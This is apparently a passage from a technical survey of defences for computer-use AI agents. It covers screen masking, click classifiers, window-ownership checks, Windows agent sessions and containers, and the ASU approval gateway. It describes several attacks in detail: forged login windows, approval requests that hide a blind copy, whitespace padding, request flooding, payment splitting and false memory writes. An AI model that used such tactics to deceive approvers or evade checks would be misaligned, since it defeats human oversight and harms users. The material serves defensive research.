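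SA-CUA would protect an agent from a web page that imitates a system password window, because it masks the page's content, including the imitation. It is not designed to handle forgeries by a malicious desktop program, because Seip and colleagues assume that attackers control only content such as posts, files and e-mails, and never the operating system or an application's own interface. SA-CUA therefore trusts window frames, menus and toolbars by default, though a malicious program could create its own.

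Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, also mask untrusted content, but they fix how the agent may use it before reading it. If *T* is the trusted part of the screen and *U* the untrusted part, the next action must have the form

*a* = *f*_act(*T*, *f*_end(*U*))

The function *f*_end selects the information to take from *U*, and *f*_act determines how that information may affect the action. The planner writes both as a short program without seeing *U*. In the paper's example, a shop owner asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description. The review can determine what the agent types but not which field the agent types into. Secure-CUA then finds that field on the masked screen, so a misleading advertisement cannot redirect the click.

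Secure-CUA completed 53.6% of 400 web tasks, compared with 55.1% for an unprotected agent. These tasks contained no attacks, so the argument that Secure-CUA is secure rests on its design. The design assumes that the trusted parts of the screen are already identified, whereas SA-CUA has to identify them itself and hides too much as a result. The two systems were also tested on different tasks, but the comparison suggests that with reliable labels from the display server and the browser, masking could reduce task completion much less.

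### A second opinion on each click

Other defences judge each click without changing what the planner sees. The classifier that Liu and colleagues published in March 2026 runs outside the agent. It compares the image around the click with examples of permitted and restricted buttons, and the model's stated reasoning with descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. It blocks the click if either comparison indicates danger, and takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre processor.

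| Test | Dangerous or wrong clicks blocked | Correct or safe clicks allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 260 screenshots of professional software, with simulated clicks | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| 13 scenarios from a benchmark of harmful actions | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| 20 scenarios with neutral buttons such as "Send" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The image comparison alone missed every dangerous click on a neutral button, because the button looks the same whether the agent is sending a weekly report or stolen passwords. The stated reasoning revealed the difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the seven clicks blocked in the 13 scenarios was a real mismatch between the model's intention and its target. The classifier blocked the other six because the buttons themselves looked dangerous.

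False alarms would be a serious problem in long tasks. If the classifier allows 88.8% of correct clicks and its errors are independent, a 20-click task has a 9% chance of finishing without a false alarm.

Liu and colleagues also note that the classifier does not examine the text an agent types or recognise harm that builds up over several harmless-looking clicks. They did not test it against attackers who try to fool it. Each organisation must also supply its own examples. When the researchers used examples from a different field, the text comparison rejected every safe instruction.

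A forged password prompt would probably pass both comparisons, because its "OK" button looks normal and the model truthfully explains that it is logging in as the user asked.

### Defences trained into models

Zhang, Hua and colleagues trained a separate model to classify each proposed click as legitimate, ineffective or deceptive. During training, the basic penalty for approving a deceptive click was ten times that for rejecting a legitimate one. They also used another model to turn the classifier's mistakes into written advice, which the classifier received before assessing each click.

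With this evaluator, deception succeeded against UI-TARS-1.5-7B in 1.5% of tasks, down from 23.5%, and the agent completed 58% of tasks, up from 43.5%. With a smaller evaluator, deception never succeeded, but the agent completed only 35.5% of tasks. The test tasks came from the same collection as the training examples, so unfamiliar kinds of deception might succeed more often.

Frontier models have much stronger defences of their own. Seip and colleagues tried ten of their hardest attacks on two Claude models with Anthropic's default safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, each time sending a sales report to someone whose e-mail address resembled a colleague's. In both cases, the request fitted the user's task and only the sender was false, much as in login spoofing.

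### A forged password prompt, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to log in to a chat program, and malware covers that program with an exact copy of its login window. The controlling program stores the password, and the model can request its use but cannot read it. If the display server labelled windows and checked their owners, the defence would not depend on the model noticing the fake window.

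1. The display server sends a screenshot and a list of windows. The list gives the false window's owner as "photo-helper", and the same name appears on its border.
2. The model overlooks the label and asks the controlling program to enter the password at the point (*x*, *y*).
3. The controlling program looks up which programs may receive this password. Only the chat program may, so it sends the click and the text to the display server with that condition attached.
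4. At the time of the click, *T*_act, the display server finds the topmost window at that point. It delivers the input only if owner(*x*, *y*, *T*_act) = chat program and no other program's window covers any part of the login window.
5. The owner is "photo-helper", so the display server discards the input and the controlling program alerts the user.

The model's mistake in the second step does no harm. The attack also fails if the false window opens after the screenshot, because the display server checks the window's ownership when it delivers the input. It has to repeat the check for every keystroke, since another window could take keyboard focus halfway through the password.

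This design is a proposal, although Qubes already labels windows and Xu has shown that a check before each click can be fast. It works only if the display server can identify programs reliably, which is difficult on an ordinary Linux desktop. Malware in the same account may be able to load its code into the real chat program, and the display server would then report the expected owner. Running the chat program in its own virtual machine, as Qubes can, would prevent this.

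The design also protects websites less well than it protects separate programs. A genuine login page and a false one can both appear in a browser window, so the browser would have to report the page's address and check which element receives the click. Without that check, an attack using a transparent layer inside the page would still work.

The controlling program should not answer the system's own password and permission prompts. Malware can trigger a genuine prompt, which would pass every check of window ownership, so a person would still have to decide whether to grant the request.

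## Keeping human approval out of the agent's reach

When an AI agent asks a person for permission to send money or delete a file, the click on "Approve" must come from the person, and the text above the button must describe what will run. An agent that runs in the person's own session can undermine both requirements, because it can click the button itself and often writes the text.

An operating system can keep an agent away from the approval button by putting the two on separate desktops. But a person may still willingly approve an action if its description leaves out the harmful part.

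### A separate account and desktop

In October 2025 Microsoft announced a preview of Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in Windows apps. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the agent runs in its own standard account instead of the user's. It works in an agent workspace, which has its own desktop and limits how much of the user's desktop the agent can see.

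Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that the first version of the agent's workspace runs in a separate Windows session. Vista used the same kind of separation to keep services away from users' programs. Window messages and synthetic clicks from ordinary programs stay within one session, so the agent can't click a prompt on the person's desktop. Windows therefore doesn't have to determine whether each click came from a device or from software, which its input flags can't reliably show.

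The agent has its own account, so the computer records its actions under a different name from the person's. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) introduces an Agent ID for auditing those actions. If a person tried to shut down the PC during an agent's task, early versions warned that someone else was still using it.

The workspace is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. Agents can then request access to six of the user's folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. In preview builds since December 2025, Windows prompts the user for consent by default. The user can also set each agent's access to "always" or "never".

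Shared folders offer a way around the separation. A malicious web page might trick the agent into saving a harmful program in the user's Desktop folder. If the user opened the program, it would run in the user's session, where it could draw false windows or click buttons.

Microsoft says the workspace relies on "recognized security boundaries" that it will defend under its usual policy for security fixes. It made no such promise for UAC. The promise is plausible because Windows already treats the separation between two users' sessions as a security boundary.

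### Microsoft Execution Containers

In June 2026 Microsoft announced a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), tools that developers can use to contain their agents. A developer or administrator writes a policy listing the files and network destinations that an agent may use, and the system enforces it while the agent runs. Microsoft's release announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, says the policy stays outside the agent's control, so neither the agent nor any code it writes can grant itself more access. MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026).

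MXC supports several kinds of container. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes the two that most affect human approval.

| | Process isolation | Session isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | In the user's environment | In a separate Windows session with its own account |
| What it separates from the code | Files and network destinations outside the policy | The user's desktop, clipboard, windows and input devices |
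| Intended use | Running code that a model has just written | Long tasks that run alongside the user's own work |

Microsoft recommends session isolation for agents that need a desktop, but the preview supported only non-interactive sessions. These suit scripts and background programs but not agents that need to see and click windows. Microsoft left further capabilities for later releases.

Neither Spcnet.it nor CodeReport Global reported in October that MXC supports interactive sessions. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) lists isolated Windows sessions among the available containers. It also describes policies for the clipboard, display access and interaction with the graphical interface, which it describes as most relevant to agents in those sessions. This suggests that Microsoft is preparing for interactive use, but developers of computer-use agents should check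 that MXC supports it before relying on session isolation.

Some agents will still run in the user's session. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes, as an example, a coding agent that runs there but executes its tools and generated code in containers. It adds that human confirmation "can remain part of the workflow" for sensitive actions. If the confirmation is an ordinary window, any part of the agent outside a container may be able to click it.

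### Does a separate session stop forged windows?

Microsoft says that session isolation mitigates "UI spoofing" (forged windows) and "input injection" (synthetic input). Whether this is true depends on where the forging software runs and whom it is meant to deceive.

| Who draws the false window | Who sees it | Does a separate session prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, or malware in its session | The person, on their own desktop | Yes |
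| Malware in the person's session | The agent | Yes |
| Malware in the agent's session | The agent | No |
| A web page that the agent opens | The agent | No |
| Malware in the person's session | The person | No |

Session isolation thus protects the person's desktop from the agent. It also protects the agent from malware already running in the person's session. Such malware cannot draw on the agent's desktop, so it could not cover the agent's chat program with a false login window.

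Malware can still get into the agent's session. The agent might download and start it, or the person might have installed a malicious app for all users of the computer, and agents in Microsoft's workspace can open all such apps by default. Once malware runs next to the chat program, the agent again sees only a screenshot in which the false login window looks genuine. Microsoft's claim therefore does not cover the agent's own view of its screen, so the agent still needs protections such as window labels or a check of who owns the window at each click.

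A viewer that shows the person the agent's desktop can also make forgery possible again. If the viewer can fill the whole screen, a program in the agent's session could imitate the person's own desktop inside it. The viewer therefore needs a permanent frame that the agent's programs cannot draw over, like the borders in Qubes.

### Agents on macOS, on Android and in browsers

On macOS, a computer-use agent usually runs in the user's session, with the user's permission to record the screen and send input. The agent can therefore click approval boxes drawn by ordinary programs, including any meant for approving the agent's own actions.

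Android agents often use the same screen as the person too, as did the five that Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested. Android 16's protection for sensitive screens restricts only accessibility services, so it would not stop an agent that sends taps another way from pressing an approval button.

A browser agent can run on a different machine from the user's. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a browser on the company's servers, so it could not click anything on the user's desktop. Microsoft's *MCP tool overview* describes a similar arrangement, Windows 365 for Agents, which gives an agent a Windows PC in the cloud. Moving the browser does not limit what the agent can do on a website once someone has logged in.

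### Handing control back for a password

When a website asks for a password, the agent can stop and let the person type it. Operator asked users to take over for logins and payment details, and OpenAI said Operator took no screenshots while they typed. People can also take over from Copilot Actions in its workspace. With Windows 365 for Agents, a person can watch or assist through screen sharing.

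This keeps the password from the AI model if the controlling program really stops capturing the screen and keyboard. The person also knows things the agent may not, such as whether they expected to log in to this website.

When a person types into the agent's session, malware there can record the keystrokes because it runs in the same account as the window that receives them. It could also draw a fake login window and wait for the agent to request the person's help. This is ordinary login spoofing, on a desktop where an AI system has been opening files and web pages from strangers. Pressing Ctrl+Alt+Del won't expose the fake window, because the person's own computer acts on the keys first.

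A safer design would keep the secret out of the agent's session. The person could approve the login with a passkey on their phone, so a fake website would have no password to collect. If the website requires a password, a trusted program on the person's own desktop could accept it, check the website's address, and send it only to the genuine site. An administrator's password should never go into the agent's session, because it could give access to the rest of the computer.

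Handing control back to the person for login also protects only the password. After the person logs in, the agent usually continues in the same browser and can do whatever the website allows. CodeReport Global makes a similar point about MXC, that a sandbox can keep a program away from local files but cannot control what an agent may change through an account on GitHub or another remote service. For those actions, a person needs to approve each consequential step.

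### An approval for one exact action

Suppose a user asks an agent to e-mail a report to their boss. A compromised agent prepares the e-mail but adds a blind copy to an attacker's address. It then asks for approval to send the report to the boss, without mentioning the blind copy. The user clicks "Approve" on their own desktop, which the agent can't reach, and the attacker receives the report.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses this example to compare two approval screens. The agent wrote one screen, which did not mention the blind copy. Trusted software generated the other from the e-mail that was about to go out, with both recipients named in the title and a warning below that gave the number of recipients. When 15 AI models acted as approvers, all of them approved the e-mail when shown the agent's screen and refused it when shown the other. One model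 approved the agent's version on the grounds that it matched the user's request "exactly".

The second screen is an example of trusted rendering, in which trusted code describes the actual action to the approver. It works together with effect binding, which makes the approval valid only for that action. European payment rules already require something similar. A customer must see the amount and the payee while authorising a remote payment, and the authorisation code becomes invalid if either changes.

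Kodathala and colleagues built a system called Agent Step-Up (ASU) that combines both. It relies on a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent cannot control. The agent has to send its consequential actions through the gateway, which works as follows:

1. The agent sends the gateway a request *q*, such as a call to the e-mail tool with its recipients, subject and text.
2. The gateway converts the request into a standard description, Δ = Canon(*q*). This lists the tool and every argument but leaves out the agent's explanation. The gateway then computes a short fingerprint, *h* = *H*(Δ), which in practice changes if any detail changes.
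3. If the gateway's policy requires approval, it stores Δ and gives the agent only an identification number, *id*.
4. The user opens the gateway's approval page on their phone. The page displays a card computed from Δ. The agent's explanation appears separately, in a closed box labelled as untrusted.
5. The user approves with a passkey, which also confirms that they unlocked it. The phone signs a challenge that the gateway computes as

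   *c* = *H*(*tag*, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*)

   where *tag* is a fixed label, *n* is a fresh number, and *g* identifies any permission for similar actions that the user has added.
6. The agent repeats its request with the identification number. The gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the stored Δ. If the agent has sent different arguments this time, the gateway refuses.

In the e-mail example, the agent cannot hide the blind copy, because the card comes from Δ. It cannot add the copy after the approval either, because the gateway sends the stored e-mail.

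An attacker may also try to make the card misleading. In one attack, the agent put 3,000 blank characters before a harmful command to push it off the screen. ASU replaces the blanks with a marker showing how many there were. It also keeps argument names chosen by the agent in a separate part of the card, so the agent cannot make an invented label such as "Verified by client" look official.

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that ASU carries out only what the user approved. The proof needs three assumptions:

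- The user decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- The agent cannot register a passkey of its own before the user does.
- The approval page shows the same action that the phone signs.

Tamarin found an attack whenever any one of these assumptions was removed. The last assumption is necessary because a passkey does not display what it signs. The phone and the gateway therefore belong to the trusted computing base.

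### How existing agent software handles approval

Many developers get their approval step from a framework for building agents. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten such frameworks. They could test effect binding in eight, and in four of those someone could change the action after the user had approved it.

Two of the four, LangGraph and Agno, save a paused task and later resume it with whatever arguments the saved copy contains. Anyone who can alter the saved copy can therefore replace an approved payment with a different one. An earlier study reported this flaw in Agno up to version 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in version 3.1.3, the latest they tested.

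These results apply to each framework's approval step as provided. Developers can close several of the gaps, for instance by resuming tasks only from a service that the agent cannot reach.

Designs made specifically for approvals did better. Google's Agent Payments Protocol rejected every attempt to change what the user had authorised. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also blocked an action that differed from the approved one.

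Displays were a more common weakness. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools, lets a tool's server show the user a form. In one test, payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went ahead after a reply of "accept". The protocol's specification directs sensitive requests to a different mode, so the test shows a risk of using the form for payments.

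### How well binding and trusted cards worked

Kodathala and colleagues evaluated ASU with simulated approvers instead of human subjects. These programs overlook certain details or accept certain text as true at rates the researchers chose. The results show how the designs behave under these assumptions, but they don't measure how often people would catch the attacks.

| Attack | Simulated approver | Success against a weaker design | Success against ASU |
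|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the action after approval | Overlooks some details | 100% when the approval covers a whole session | 0% |
| Passing off a harmful action as the user's request | Compares what it sees with the task | 54% when the agent writes the card | 3% |
| Passing off a harmful action as the user's request | Believes the agent's text whenever it appears | 54% when the agent writes the card | 54% |
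| Flooding the user with requests | Overlooks some details | 100% without limits on requests | 45% to 60% |

Effect binding is the most dependable part of the design because it does not rely on the approver's attention. The gateway compares fingerprints and refuses an altered action, even if the approver never read the card.

Trusted rendering depends much more on the approver. The tests with false descriptions used 609 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo, a standard prompt-injection benchmark. When the approver compared the card with the task, ASU cut the attacks' success rate from 54% to 3%. The attacks that still succeeded used actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

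The card did not help an approver that believed the agent, because ASU still displayed the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation cut the success rate for this approver to 5%. This is a good reason to leave the agent's text off the approval screen unless the user needs it to understand the request.

A shorter card can be less safe. The researchers also tested a card that showed only the payee and the amount, as some banks do for transfers. With an approver that overlooked some details, 20% of attacks succeeded against this card, compared with 6% against the full one. An e-mail can do harm through its text or an extra recipient, and the shorter card showed neither.

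### AI models as approvers

Some products let an AI model approve an agent's actions instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues therefore gave 15 models from nine companies the same 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. Most of the models were from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% with the trusted card. The agent's description contained no trace of extra recipients or hidden text, so the models never caught these without the card, but they always caught them with it. With the card, the models did worst when the agent had replaced a value with another plausible one, though they still refused 88% of those attacks.

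The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, but none when they saw the agent's description. Of the 103 refusals, 88 cited placeholder text as a reason. The researchers had put placeholders in messages to avoid using real content, and these appeared on the card but not in the agent's description. Refusing to send a "report placeholder" to someone's boss is arguably correct. Without those 88 cases, the rate would have been about 2%.

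The placeholders do not explain the models' success against attacks. Even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a missed attack, the models would still have caught 92% of the attacks.

The explanation on the card misled the simulated approver that accepted the agent's claims, but it did not mislead these models. Removing it changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. A model's approval may be a useful check on the agent, but it provides no evidence that a person agreed.

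### What a second device adds

ASU asks for approval on the user's phone. Kodathala and colleagues also tested a version that displayed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer. The second device itself made no measurable difference. The results were identical in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and approver in a separate set of scripted attacks. The other three differed because only the phone version offered to allow similar actions in future.

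The tests were not designed to show the phone's main advantage, which is that it would still show the real request if malware could alter the computer's display or click the button. The researchers let the attacker control the agent but never the display, so the card on the computer was as trustworthy as the one on the phone. A signature from the phone also lets an outsider check later which action the user's device approved.

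A trusted card on the person's desktop may therefore be enough for many actions if the agent is confined to its own session. The agent could not draw over the card or click it, although malware in the person's session might. Kodathala and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for browsers in another 2026 design, the Verifiable Action Card. The browser works out what the agent is about to do, displays it in its own interface outside the web page, and checks the action again just before carrying it out.

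The option to allow similar actions had mixed effects. When the approver read the cards but sometimes overlooked a changed recipient, the option cut the success rate of attempts to reuse an approval for a different recipient from 20% to zero, because the permission did not cover new recipients. When the approver often clicked without reading, the rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless click could authorise several later actions.

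### Too many requests, or none

An agent that cannot forge an approval can still keep asking until it gets one. Kodathala and colleagues checked whether existing frameworks limit the number of requests, and found no limit in any of the seven cases they could test. In five of the frameworks, the agent could make 20 requests in a single step.

ASU shows one request per session at a time, merges repeated ones and accepts at most six calls a minute. After three refusals, it locks the agent out. Floods of requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with a simulated approver that overlooked some details. The limits reduce the number of attempts, but the approver can still make a mistake on each remaining one. Real people may do worse than a fixed error rate suggests, because they learn to stop reading repeated prompts.

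Asking for approval less often only partly solves the problem of careless approval. In a simulation where each prompt made the approver more careless, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when ASU asked about everything and in 62% when it asked about nothing. Asking only about amounts and new payees lowered the rate to 31%, but most of the remaining successful attacks used actions that no longer triggered a prompt. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumption about how quickly people tire.

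An agent can also avoid a prompt by keeping each action below the level that triggers one. In tests, splitting a large payment into small ones worked every time when the policy set no overall limit, but a limit on the total stopped it. By default, ASU prompts the user again after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, even if the user has already allowed similar payments. The limit did not stop an agent from writing false information to its own memory and claiming that the user had requested it, because the policy in that test allowed such writes without approval.
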